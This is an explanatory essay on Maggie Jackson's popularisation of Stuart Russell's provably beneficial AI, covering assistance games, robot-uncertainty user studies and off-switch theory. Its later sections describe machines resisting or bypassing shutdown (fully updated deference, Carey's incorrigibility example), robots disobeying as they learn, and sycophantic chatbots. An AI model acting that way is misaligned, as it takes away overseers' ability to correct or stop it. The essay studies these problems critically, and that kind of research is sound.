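# Maggie Jackson's account of Stuart Russell's provably beneficial AI

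## Russell's proposal and Jackson's writing about it

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that engineers should build artificial intelligence (AI) to pursue what people want while leaving it unsure what that is. He expects such a machine to ask permission, accept correction and let people switch it off. He calls the goal "provably beneficial" AI. Maggie Jackson, a journalist who writes about technology and attention, has presented Russell's proposal to readers with no technical background, chiefly in the last chapter of *Uncertain* (2023), her book in praise of being unsure. She uses the term "I-Don't-Know robot" for a machine that is unsure and shows it.

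### Why a book about human doubt ends with robots

Jackson worked as a foreign correspondent for the Associated Press in Asia and Europe, according to Sounds True's *Maggie Jackson*, a publisher's profile. She also wrote the Boston Globe column "Balancing Acts". Her earlier book *Distracted* came out in June 2008, and Nieman Reports' *Maggie Jackson* gives its subtitle as "The Erosion of Attention and the Coming Dark Age". A second edition followed in 2018. In 2020 the book won an award for scholarship in the "ecology of culture", according to Bard Graduate Center's *Maggie Jackson*.

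By her own account, Jackson wanted to know which thinking skills people need in a fast age full of technology, and she pictured one opening chapter on uncertainty as a hurdle on the way to an answer. New research on creativity, curiosity and resilience persuaded her that she had misunderstood uncertainty, and the chapter grew into a book. Its chapters on forgetting, tolerance and collaboration lead up to the eighth and last, "An I-Don't-Know Robot and the Future of Uncertainty". AI is a small part of the book. Library Journal's reviewer recommended it to readers interested in psychology, sociology, management or the philosophy of science, and did not mention AI.

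Jackson writes about robots because she sees in AI the same habit of mind that she criticizes in people. In *My 3 Greatest Revelations*, Jackson (2023) writes that the field has from the start taken being smart to mean achieving one's goals, and that its systems treat anything unexpected as something to ignore or remove. She also thinks AI could influence people in turn. In the Templeton Ideas Podcast's *How Uncertainty Can Lead to Childlike Wonder*, she imagines a robot housekeeper that stops to ask how its owner would like the coffee, and suggests that living with such machines might change how people see technology. She told the interviewer that she had written about technology with growing alarm since the mid-1990s, and that this idea gave her more hope than anything she had come across in a long time.

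"Uncertainty" means different things for people and for Russell's machines, though. Jackson uses it for people's awareness of the limits of their knowledge, which brings on a stress response and, according to the research she reports, wider attention and better working memory. In Russell's machines, uncertainty is a set of probabilities for the possible aims, which a machine can have without anything resembling human unease. The comparison may still be a good way to teach the idea, but findings about stress hormones are no evidence that Russell's machines would work.

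Jackson has dealt with AI and uncertainty in six texts, and they differ a good deal in how much room they give Russell:

- *Uncertain*, which Prometheus Books published on 7 November 2023.
- An interview with the Templeton Ideas Podcast, dated 20 November 2023. Her answer about AI explains the idea without naming Russell.
- Jackson's essay in the magazine Nautilus, 5 December 2023, which also leaves him unnamed.
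- Skeptic's *AI and Uncertainty*, 3 May 2024, an excerpt from *Uncertain* that Jackson adapted herself. It draws on her conversations with Russell and with roboticists who are turning his idea into working systems.
- A short essay for Elon University, which Jackson (2025) wrote in January of that year. One sentence names Russell and the push to make AI "unsure in its aims".
- A second Elon essay, Jackson's *Muster agency; avoid complacency* (2026), written in January 2026. It warns people against deferring to AI and mentions neither Russell nor unsure machines. The university's listing, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Posts Tagged Maggie Jackson*, dates it to April 2026.

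Of the five shorter texts, the Skeptic excerpt contains by far the most material on Russell. It is adapted from the book, so points missing from it may well appear there.

### The standard model and what it leaves out

Russell's argument uses a few terms from decision theory. An *objective* is what designers build a machine to achieve. They often write it as a reward function, a rule that gives a score to each thing that can happen. *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an essay Russell wrote before his book on the subject, uses backgammon as an example. The score can be zero for every move until the game ends and then a number between −192 and +192, depending on who won and how. That short rule defines the whole task, even though working out how good a given position is takes a lot of calculation. *Human preferences* are how people rank possible futures, all things considered. Russell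 worries that machines' objectives will not match these preferences.

*Probability* here means a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely an agent considers something, which it revises as evidence comes in. The *expected value* of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to open a window. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to its owner liking the fresh air, which would be worth +10 to her, and 0.3 to her hating the draft, which would be worth −20. The expected value of opening the window is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1. Leaving it shut is worth 0, so a robot that maximizes expected value opens the window.

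In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model". In this model, the better a machine is at choosing actions that are likely to achieve its objective, the more intelligent it is. People supply the objective, and the machine works out the actions. Control engineers, statisticians and economists work in much the same way, with costs to minimize or welfare to maximize. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes this objective as fixed and known, so the machine has no uncertainty about it and nothing to learn about it.

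Machines built on this model can be uncertain about everything except their objective. In the 1980s AI researchers stopped assuming that a system knows the state of the world and the effects of its actions, and probability became their main tool for handling what it does not know. A self-driving car can therefore be uncertain whether the shape ahead is a pedestrian. But researchers hardly considered a machine's uncertainty about what people want it to achieve. Russell writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that it is not at all clear why his colleagues missed this, since even a task as ordinary as recommending a medical treatment has no precise objective that anyone could write down in advance.

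Russell's favorite example of an objective with something missing is the one given to software that chooses what social media users see. Designers typically reward the software for click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. It can raise click-through by showing people what they like, but also by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. Russell holds that users with extreme political views are more predictable, so software that learns from clicks could drift toward showing whatever makes its users more extreme, although nobody asked for that. The reward function has no term for people's interest in making up their own minds, so the software receives no penalty for undermining it.

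Russell's reasoning here is stronger than the evidence for what happened. In the book he names the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he writes only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization, and the source he cites for the manipulation is a 2019 Wired article that he co-wrote. Quanta Magazine, in a January 2020 article on his work, reports a similar case at YouTube, where the objective was viewing time. YouTube recommended white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial to a researcher who had watched footage of Donald Trump's rallies. Quanta also mentions research suggesting that the recommendations helped to radicalize people. One user's recommendations are weak evidence about billions of users, but they are enough to show how an objective can leave out something that matters, which is all the example is meant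 to do.

When designers add a missing term to a machine's objective, they uncover another preference that nobody had thought to list. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, gave Quanta Magazine the example of self-driving cars. People say they want "collision avoidance", but a car that gives this too much weight drives slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. Sadigh has been stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stalled because of something like a plastic bag in the wind.

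Giving a machine a fixed objective does little harm in chess, because the rules define winning. Russell thinks people have very little chance of specifying an objective completely and correctly outside such artificial settings, and that the errors do more harm as machines improve. A weak machine with a flawed objective fails in small ways, but a very capable one achieves that objective and can be expected to gather resources and resist interference in the process. Russell takes the warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine, they had better be sure that its purpose "is the purpose which we really desire".

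### The three principles

Russell dates his alternative to 2014, when he was on sabbatical in Paris and sang in a choir. He was on the Metro to rehearsal, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, when it struck him that the purpose of AI was in some sense the overall quality of human experience. That left the problem of how a machine could know what makes human experience better. A few months later he discussed this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and saw that a machine could find out by inverse reinforcement learning, a method Russell had introduced in 1998 for inferring the objective that would explain someone's behavior. Quanta Magazine told the Metro story in 2020, and Jackson opens her Skeptic excerpt with it.

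*Human Compatible* condenses the result into three principles:

1. A machine has one objective only, which is to realize human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behavior is the ultimate source of information about them.

Under the first principle, the machine has no interests of its own. In his earlier essay, Russell says explicitly that it has no innate desire to protect itself, and he uses "values" where the book uses "preferences". The book's term is closer to the underlying theory, in which anyone who ranks outcomes consistently (preferring A to C whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, and meeting a few similar conditions) can be described as maximizing the expected value of some score. Real people disagree with each other, change their minds and sometimes wish each other harm. Russell says that how a machine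 should weigh one person against another is an open problem.

The earlier essay says that the machine may never become completely certain, although the word "initially" in the second principle might suggest that its uncertainty ends once it has learned enough. In the Skeptic excerpt, Russell goes further, telling Jackson in 2022 that a key part of his insight in Paris was that the uncertainty is permanent. This matters because, if uncertainty is what makes a machine defer to people, a machine that is no longer uncertain may stop deferring.

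The second principle would have no effect without some source of evidence, which the third provides. If the robot in the window example can learn nothing more about its owner, it should act on the average of the values it considers possible, exactly as if its designers had fixed the value of an open window at +1. Russell makes the general point that when no further evidence about the objective can arrive, the best behavior under an uncertain objective is the same as the best behavior under its average. He suggests this may be one reason AI researchers ignored uncertainty about objectives for so long.

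Suppose instead that the robot can ask first, that asking has no downside, and that the owner answers truthfully. She says yes with probability 0.7, and the open window is worth +10 to her. She says no with probability 0.3, in which case the window stays shut and the value is 0. The expected value of asking first is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0, or +7, compared with +1 for going ahead without asking. A robot with a fixed score of +1 has no reason to ask, because no answer could change its score. Russell sees this flow of information from people to a machine already at work as the main difference between his model and the standard one. He and his colleagues have formalized it as assistance games, in which a person and a machine share the person's objective but only the person knows it. The same framework includes the off-switch game, a small model of when a machine gains by letting a person turn it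 off.

### What "provably" promises

"Provably beneficial" is a weaker claim than "certain to be safe", because a proof shows only that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions. If one of those assumptions is false of a real machine or the people around it, the proof is still valid mathematics, but it doesn't guarantee anything about that machine.

Russell acknowledges this in the earlier essay, where he claims provable benefit "at least in simple cases" and under assumptions that he calls "reasonable (if not strictly true)". He compares the situation with structural engineering. No steel beam is perfectly rigid, but an engineer may calculate as though it were if the forces are small enough to bend the real beam only slightly. Such a result is useful only if the real case stays close enough to the assumed one. Engineers can use measurements to determine how close is enough for steel,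 but human behavior is much harder to check in this way.

Russell reports in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that a robot that solves an assistance game has "non-negative value" to the person it serves, under assumptions about the robot's prior, the probabilities it starts with. One kind of assumption concerns which preferences the prior allows for. If the robot starts by giving a person's true preferences a probability of zero, no amount of evidence will lead it to them. The theorem rules out a robot that leaves people worse off on average, but because "non-negative" includes zero, it does not guarantee that the robot will be much use.

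Russell would eventually like a far more ambitious theorem. It would describe a machine's parts, their connections and how they learn, then show that, with very high probability, the machine's behavior comes very close in value to the best that any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could do for people. This would have to hold no matter how intelligent the parts became. In *Human Compatible*, he wrote that researchers were a long way from proving anything like this for really intelligent machines in the real world.

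His popular writing is not always so careful. In the first chapter of the same book, Russell tells general readers, without conditions, that machines unsure of their objectives "will necessarily defer to humans". *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* makes a weaker claim, that a robot unsure of a person's preferences has a non-negative incentive to let itself be switched off. That incentive could be zero, in which case the robot need not defer. Russell had therefore simplified the mathematics for a general audience before Jackson did.

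## Jackson's case for machines that doubt

Jackson makes her argument through scenes. In Skeptic she takes one idea from Russell's evening on the Paris Metro, that a machine must be unsure what people want in order to keep learning it. Russell told her that such a machine can work with people instead of "just watching from above". She then went to see what researchers had built on this idea.

### A push on a coffee cup

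Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley and a protégé of Russell's, showed Jackson two short videos of a robot arm carrying a coffee cup over a table. In the first, the arm holds the cup several feet up. A graduate student named Ellis tries to push the arm lower because, in the scenario, this is his favorite mug and a fall from that height would break it. The arm gives way but returns to its original path as soon as he lets go. Jackson concludes that this robot treats a person as an obstacle. In the second video, Ellis pushes once and steps back, and the arm carries the cup a few inches above the table for the rest of the way. Jackson concludes that this robot treats him as a teacher.

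The research behind the videos is certainly that reported in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, a 2017 conference paper by Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, including Dragan. The paper includes the same example of a mug held too high and the participant's comment that Jackson quotes: "The robot seemed to quickly figure out what I cared about".

Their robot scores each possible path by a few features, such as the cup's height above the table, and multiplies each feature by a weight. The person knows the right weights and the robot does not. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push and takes the result as the path the person wants. It then changes each weight by this rule:

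new weight = old weight + α × (feature's total on the person's path − feature's total on the robot's path)

The positive number α sets how far one push moves the weights. Suppose α is 1 and the weight on height starts at 0. If height totals 0.8 on the robot's path and 0.5 on the person's, the new weight is 0 + 1 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.3. Height now counts against a path, so the robot plans a lower one for the rest of the task.

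Bajcsy and her colleagues compared this robot with one that yielded to pushes in the same way but never changed its weights. Ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds, corrected both robots in three tasks: keeping a cup upright, keeping it close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. With the learning robot, people pushed less hard and for less time, and the cup's path came closer to the right one. On seven-point scales, they rated the learning robot 5.10 for understanding what they wanted, against 1.70 for the fixed robot, and 4.80 against 1.80 for collaboration.

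These results support Jackson's summary that people working with uncertain robots perform better with less time and effort, but they come from a narrow test. The researchers had no way to measure each person's private preferences, so they chose the right behavior themselves and demonstrated it to the participants beforehand. They also told the robot which two features mattered in each task. People could therefore convey a known target to the robot by pushing it, which is some way short of a machine discovering the shifting goals Jackson writes about.

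Whether the learning robot is "uncertain" is also debatable. In the full version of the method, the robot would keep a probability for every possible set of weights. That takes too much computation to do while the arm is moving, so the robot keeps only its best estimate and plans as though it were correct. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) explain in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, a longer account of the same work, that the robot always uses the information it has and never looks for more. It would not, for example, ask Ellis how high he likes his mug. Dragan told Jackson that with uncertainty "you realize you need more input", but this robot doesn't seek any. Strictly, the experiment compares a robot that revises its objective with one that doesn't.

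I think the mathematics gives Jackson a good reply, even so.

The number α measures how widely the robot's starting beliefs spread around its first guess. If the robot began with no doubt, α would be zero, no push would change any weight, and the robot would behave like the one in the first video. In simulations, Losey and colleagues found a negligible difference between their shortcut and a more complete solution. Jackson allows for such shortcuts when she writes of probabilistic reasoning about aims "or other equivalent mathematical capabilities".

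A robot that learns from every push can learn things nobody meant to teach it. For example, someone who pushes the cup lower may tilt it by accident. In a second study, with 12 people, Losey and colleagues compared a robot that adjusted all its weights after a push with one that adjusted only the feature the person most likely meant to correct. The robot that adjusted one feature learned better when both height and tilt were wrong at the start. When only height was wrong, it did better on tilt and worse on height.

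*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* raises a harder problem, and doubt does not solve it.

The 2018 paper deals with robots that weigh several candidate objectives when none of them is right. Such a robot picks the candidate that fits best without checking whether any of them fits. Suppose Ellis pushes the arm down because it blocks his view of the window, but the robot's candidates cover only height and speed. The robot will infer that he cares how high his mug is. The paper proposes that robots learn less from a push that none of their candidates explains well.

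### The arm that shows its doubt

The ten people in the cup study did not find the learning robot more predictable than the fixed one. For how easily they could anticipate the response to a correction, they gave the learning robot 4.70 and the fixed one 4.90. One person said that after a hard enough push the robot "would seem to fall into another mode". Jackson also writes that she could not see what had changed inside the robot in the second video.

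At Virginia Tech, Jackson tried a robot designed to show its uncertainty. Dylan Losey, who worked on the cup study, and Laura Blumenschein, an expert in soft robotics, put sets of inflatable bands at the base, in the middle and near the tip of a five-foot arm. Jackson guided the arm as it drew a line down a table. When the robot was uncertain about part of the job, such as the angle of its claw, the matching band in every set inflated, so she could feel the signal wherever she put her hands.

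*Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues, 2022) probably describes this arm. Losey and Blumenschein co-wrote it, and the bands have the same layout, but the people in the experiment guided the arm through mock welding with lasers.

In the first of two teaching studies, the researchers trained a robot on three tasks, leaving out either the beginning or the end of each so that the robot was unsure there. Ten people guided the robot's arm through each task, tried to find the part where it needed help, and taught only that part again. The robot showed its doubt as a percentage on a screen, through an inflatable pad on the table, or through a pad wrapped around the arm. With the wrapped pad, people taught fastest and the robot's confidence rose most. But the wrapped pad was not significantly better than the screen at directing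 people to the right part of the task.

Twelve people took part in the welding study, which used the bands. They taught faster with the layout Jackson describes than with a screen, mainly because they did not have to stop and look up, but their demonstrations improved about as much with either. Eight liked the layout Jackson describes best, and the other four preferred the screen.

Both studies compare ways of showing doubt. Every display gave people the same information, so neither study compares a robot that shows its doubt with one that hides it. The welders made a first attempt without any feedback and did better later, but because that attempt always came first, practice may account for some of the improvement. The researchers also randomized which feature the welding robot asked about at each stage, so the study tests whether people can follow the signals but not whether a robot's doubts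 are well founded.

Jackson acknowledges that nobody knows how much doubt a robot should show. Another robot in Losey's lab acted out many ways of stacking dishes for her, some so alike that she could not tell them apart. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026), a review of research on how robots express doubt, reports that words such as "likely" correspond only imperfectly to numerical probabilities, and that the way a robot displays doubt affects people's judgments.

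### A robot unsure about right and wrong

Jackson also mentions an experiment in which people thought a robot more intelligent when it was in the room with them and voiced doubt about a moral dilemma. She is probably referring to a laboratory experiment with 91 people and the humanoid robot Pepper, which also varied whether the robot sounded certain and whether people met it in person or on video. Each affected how people saw the robot but not what they themselves decided about the dilemma.

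Other research suggests that voicing doubt can lead people to blame a robot more. Stellmach and Lindner, in *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*, showed 80 people a video of a 3D-printed robotic head. It said it would push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five others. In one version it spoke plainly, and in the other it paused, looked around and said "hm" and "probably". People rated its competence almost identically, at 2.81 for the certain version and 2.80 for the uncertain one on a five-point scale. Among the 53 who had never heard of the dilemma, the median blame rating was 3.5 out of 5 for the certain robot and 5 for the uncertain one. A follow-up article with the same title reports a second experiment suggesting that people blamed the doubtful robot more because it seemed more human.

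These people watched a head on a screen, and most disagreed with its choice, so the results do not refute a finding about a robot in the room, but they do make it risky to generalize from that finding. In Nautilus, Jackson writes that people who work with uncertain robots do better at joint tasks and find the robots "smarter and more collaborative". The cup study measured collaboration but not intelligence. "Smarter" apparently comes from the moral-dilemma experiment, in which people and robot had no joint task. Jackson also calls the user studies "initial" in Skeptic but omits that word from the sentence in Nautilus.

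### Doubt about aims and doubt about facts

Ellis's robot is uncertain about aims, because it doesn't know what he wants. Some of Jackson's other examples concern uncertainty about facts. In Skeptic, the British computer scientist Julian Hough imagines a police robot that is 60 percent confident it has found a suspect and has orders to act on anything above 50 percent. He warns that the result could be fatal if the robot doesn't communicate its doubt. The Nautilus essay presents a similar robot, 70 percent sure that a running man is the suspect, as an example of AI that is "unsure of its aims". But this robot is unsure who the man is, and it could report the same 70 percent even if its objective were completely fixed.

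The same goes for the drug-discovery models that Jackson describes. Yoshua Bengio and other researchers in Canada built models called Generative Flow Networks, which propose many small proteins that might become antibiotics. The models keep many possible answers open, but their goal stays the same. Jackson allows for this combination in her history of the field, where she credits the computer scientist Judea Pearl with giving machines probabilities for the state of the world and adds that they kept pursuing fixed objectives.

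There is still a good case for discussing doubt about aims and doubt about facts together. Jackson argues that people who work with a machine need to know what it does not know, and a person trying to correct one needs to see both kinds of doubt. The robot might carry Ellis's mug too high because it does not know that he minds, or because it has misjudged where the table is. If it has misjudged the table and treats his push as evidence about his preferences, it will learn a preference he does not have.

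The police robot's 50 percent threshold shows how closely the two can be connected. Suppose stopping the right man does G units of good and stopping the wrong man does L units of harm. A robot that maximizes expected value acts when its confidence is above L ÷ (L + G). A threshold of 50 percent therefore treats the good and the harm as equal. If harming an innocent man is 99 times as bad as stopping the suspect is good, the threshold should be 99 percent. A human partner who hears that the robot is 60 percent confident can look again at the man's face, and one who also knows the threshold can object that it is much too low. Hough's complaint that designers hide a system's uncertainty applies to both the confidence and the threshold.

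Still, a robot that reports its doubts about a suspect may have no doubt about its orders. Showing the 60 percent lets people step in, but it gives the robot no reason of its own to accept their correction. In Russell's argument, that reason comes from uncertainty about aims, and the Nautilus example obscures the difference.

### From doubting machines to doubting people

Jackson hopes that unsure machines will make people more willing to admit doubt. Some of the scientists building them told her that the work had inspired them to be more humble and honest, and Dragan said that uncertainty "teaches you a little bit of what to aspire to". The Skeptic excerpt ends with a robot that admits its uncertainty and expects its human partner to do the same. On the Templeton Ideas Podcast, Jackson added that the research counters the idea that the human brain is a machine, and an inferior one.

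The evidence for this hope is thin. The scientists' remarks come from people who chose to build such machines. The experiment with Pepper is closer to a test of it, since participants also reported how certain they were of their own decisions, and the robot's manner had no effect on their decision-making. But one meeting with a robot provides little evidence about the effect of living with one for years, which is what Jackson has in mind.

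By January 2025, Jackson was writing more about machines that make people too sure. Jackson (2025) warned that AI-generated answers, which arrive quickly and look authoritative, may discourage people from slowing down to think. She expected more "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine over their own judgment. Russell's work was still part of her answer, and she was watching the effort to make AI unsure in its aims "and so more transparent, honest and interruptible". This overstates what uncertainty does, at least for transparency. People could not predict the learning robot in the cup study any better than the fixed one, and Losey's team had to add a display before anyone could feel what their robot arm was unsure about. In a podcast interview that March, Jackson discussed how people can remain critical thinkers when algorithms offer an illusion of certainty.

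A year later, Jackson (2026) called human complacency the biggest danger of the coming years, in an essay that does not mention Russell or his unsure machines. She cites research from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon that found some popular chatbots 50 percent more sycophantic than people. She reports that users who take a personal quarrel to a flattering chatbot become surer that they are right and less willing to make up, and that they trust it more than a neutral one. Her remedy is useful friction, meaning design that slows people down. In one study she mentions, new users of a meditation app preferred a version that required beginner tutorials over one that let them start at once. She also welcomes universities' return to oral and handwritten exams.

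In 2023 Jackson wanted machines to do more of the doubting, but in 2026 she asks people to do it. Part of the change may be due to the question she was answering, which was about which capacities people should cultivate, and she doesn't withdraw her earlier hope in the essay. Still, flattering chatbots complicate the scene with the coffee cup. Ellis's second robot is better than the first because it gives way to him, but a flattering chatbot also gives way to its user. Russell, though, wants machines to serve people's preferences all things considered, and someone in a quarrel may push for agreement while caring more about the friendship.

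## Whether an uncertain machine will let itself be switched off

Jackson writes in Skeptic that AI of Russell's kind "likely will be open to being shut down" if it senses that it might be on the wrong track. She credits this to "preliminary studies" without naming them. The main support is a theorem that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a fourth researcher proved in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The work is mathematical and did not test robots or human volunteers. Jackson's "likely" is more careful than the "will necessarily defer" of Russell's own book. But the theorem holds only under certain conditions, and she mentions just the machine's doubt, leaving out what the theorem requires of the person at the switch.

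### Why waiting pays

In the game, a machine is considering one action, which is worth u to a person. The person knows u, but the machine has only probabilities for its value. The machine can bypass the off switch and act at once, which gives the person u. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off. The machine's objective is the person's benefit, so both always get the same score.

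Suppose the person stops the machine exactly when u is negative. Waiting then yields u if the action is good and 0 if it is bad, which is the larger of the two numbers, max(u, 0). With E standing for expected value, the machine compares:

- acting: E[u]
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting: E[max(u, 0)]

For any u, max(u, 0) is at least as large as both u and 0, so its average can't fall below the value of either alternative. Waiting is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to the action doing good and some to its doing harm.

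For example, let u be +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the person blocks the harmful case. If the designers had fixed u at +4, any chance of the person stopping the machine by mistake could only reduce the expected value, so the machine would have a reason to disable the switch.

The person's decision also has to depend on u. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a person pressing the switch with a bolt of lightning. If the machine treats a shutdown as a random event, it learns nothing about u from the shutdown, and waiting is never better than the better of the other two moves.

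### People who press the wrong button

No one always switches a machine off at the right time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the toddler a big red off switch.

Suppose the person in the example errs with probability e, stopping a good action or allowing a bad one. Waiting is now worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e, or 8 − 12e. Acting is worth 4, so waiting is better only if e is below one third.

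A constant error rate is probably too harsh on people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that errors become rarer as more is at stake. They set the probability that the person allows an action worth u at 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−u ÷ β)), where a larger β means a more erratic person. With β at 10, the person wrongly stops the +10 action 27 percent of the time but lets the −20 action through only 12 percent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, so the machine still waits. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues considered the original assumptions about the machine's beliefs and human error unrealistic, so in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) they worked out the machine's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of error.

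Designers could try to compensate for human error by making the machine more uncertain than its evidence warrants. It would wait more often, but it would also be worse at picking actions worth proposing. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

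### What happens when the machine has learned enough

As a machine learns, it becomes less uncertain and so has less reason to wait. This table keeps the same two values of u, +10 and −20, and changes only the probability the machine assigns to the action being good.

| Probability that u is +10 | Value of acting | Value of waiting, if the person never errs | The machine stops waiting if the person errs more than |
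|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of the time |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% of the time |

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which Russell co-wrote, shows the same effect in simulated robots that infer a person's preferences from her orders. The robots obeyed less and less as they learned, until they followed an order only when it was the best one she could have given. The researchers also proved that always obeying is the best policy only if the person is perfectly rational. They didn't consider the robots' disobedience a defect. A car should give up the wheel to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident.

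Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who work on the risks of very capable AI, see a much bigger problem here, which they call fully updated deference. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes a machine that is unsure which of three objectives is right. It starts on one, sees its programmers heading for the off switch and concludes that it picked wrongly. If its only choices are to guess between the other two or let the programmers take over, it may well do best to let them, since they know which is right. But it could also avoid the shutdown, study people until it has nothing left to learn, and then pursue the right objective itself. A capable machine can foresee this option, so it has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

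The off-switch game excludes this move, because the person's decision is the machine's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide. In the example, suppose the machine could find out u for certain by disabling the switch and watching the person. It would then act only if u were +10, and this plan would be worth 8 minus any loss from watching. Waiting for a person who errs 10 percent of the time is worth 6.8, so the machine would disable the switch if the loss from watching were less than 1.2.

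Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this in comments that Scott Alexander published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell replied that continuing to observe is an action too, which may use up scarce resources or block a railway line, so the machine should also let people veto that. He said the machine would wait unless it was already certain what the person would decide, in which case waiting or acting would make no difference. This is true if the person never errs, but if the person does err, a machine can do better by acting even when it is far from certain, as the table shows.

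Yudkowsky and Russell disagreed more deeply about what the machine would end up believing. Yudkowsky expects that any preference-learning method people can now write down will settle on something far from what they want, and that the machine will then defend it. Russell answered that this could happen only if the machine had ruled out people's real preferences from the start. He added that if its objective ended up 0.1 percent off, people would still get at least 99.9 percent of the benefit. Alexander didn't take a side, but he thought the dispute depended on whether a machine could acquire a wrong picture of human preferences that nobody could correct. That seems right, because a machine that has learned people's preferences correctly does them little harm by refusing to stop, and they want an off switch mainly in case it has learned them wrongly.

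### Is the uncertainty permanent?

Russell's remark to Jackson that the machine's uncertainty "is permanent" seems to address these concerns, although in the exchange with Yudkowsky he describes its beliefs as "gradually converging". The two statements are compatible if "permanent" means that the doubt never quite reaches zero. But if the person sometimes errs, the remaining doubt may not be enough to make the machine defer. A machine that is 99.9 percent sure will override someone who errs once in 300 decisions.

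Giving the machine a doubt that no evidence could reduce would not help either, since it would act on the average, like the window-opening robot that can learn nothing more about its owner. Russell needs the doubt to stay large compared with people's error rate, and people's decisions to keep reducing it. The second principle doesn't guarantee this, because it requires doubt only at the start. The third works against it, because everything the machine learns from human behavior reduces its doubt.

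The best argument that a machine will stay uncertain is that people change and new questions keep coming up. Russell told Jackson that people, too, "are not born with fixed reward functions". In the game, u is the value of one particular action, so a machine might know how its owner takes her coffee and have very little idea what she would think of a plan nobody has tried. It could be nearly certain about routine matters and still have good reason to wait before doing anything unusual, which is when people would most want it to wait. The theorem doesn't cover whether this happens, which depends on how fast machines learn compared with how fast new questions arise.

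### Doubt that leaves out the truth

A machine can be uncertain how much an action is worth and still be sure that it is worth taking. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows how a single programming mistake can cause this. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In his example, an action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which, so the action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a programmer gets a sign wrong and the machine calculates 2 + 52θ instead, which is either 2 or 54.

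The faulty machine is still unsure about θ and can learn about it from the person. But the action looks harmless to the machine under either value of θ, so an order to shut down gives it no reason to stop. One time in twenty, the mistake coincides with θ = 1 and the person loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome in the game is worth more than 2, so the person can't make the game worth playing.

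Carey then has the machine obey shutdown orders automatically, whatever it calculates. The person can now order a safe action worth 1 and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which yields 0.9 on average. This works until Carey gives the faulty machine a way to bypass the point where the order takes effect, which it uses. He concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify even if the rest of the machine has many mistakes, and that the machine should have no incentive to remove it. He thinks designers could probably describe such a machine as an assistance game.

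Russell's answer to Yudkowsky also applies here, because a machine that gives no probability to the truth is not uncertain in the way Russell intends. But programmers make sign errors by accident. Work by Milli and colleagues offers some protection. In their simulations, robots that lacked some of the features the person cared about obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with superfluous features erred toward obedience and still did better than one that always obeyed. So designers should give the machine too many possibilities rather than too few. The researchers also had a robot obey its first ten orders while checking whether its own method would have led it to the same actions. If the method would often have led to different actions, the robot kept obeying.

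Carey doubts that such a check catches enough errors. A machine might be unable to tell a good action from a bad one and give both the same label. It would predict the person's choices perfectly and pass the check, then carry out the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the machine would never obey the order to do so.

### Listening without obeying

Jackson describes a person's wish to turn the robot off as "just another morsel of information" for an uncertain machine. This describes the theory accurately, but it also shows why critics worry that other information can outweigh the person's wish.

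*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which an assistant called Rob may book a hotel for Alice. Rob considers every value of the booking to Alice between −10 and +90 equally likely, so booking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer always reflects her preferences, asking her first is worth 40.5. But Rob may mishear her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. If the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2 percent, Rob should book without asking.

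Rob would still never lose by hearing Alice's answer if he could then do as he liked. With a 2 percent chance of error, he would listen and book the hotel whatever she said. Uncertainty therefore gives a machine a much firmer reason to learn from someone than to defer to them.

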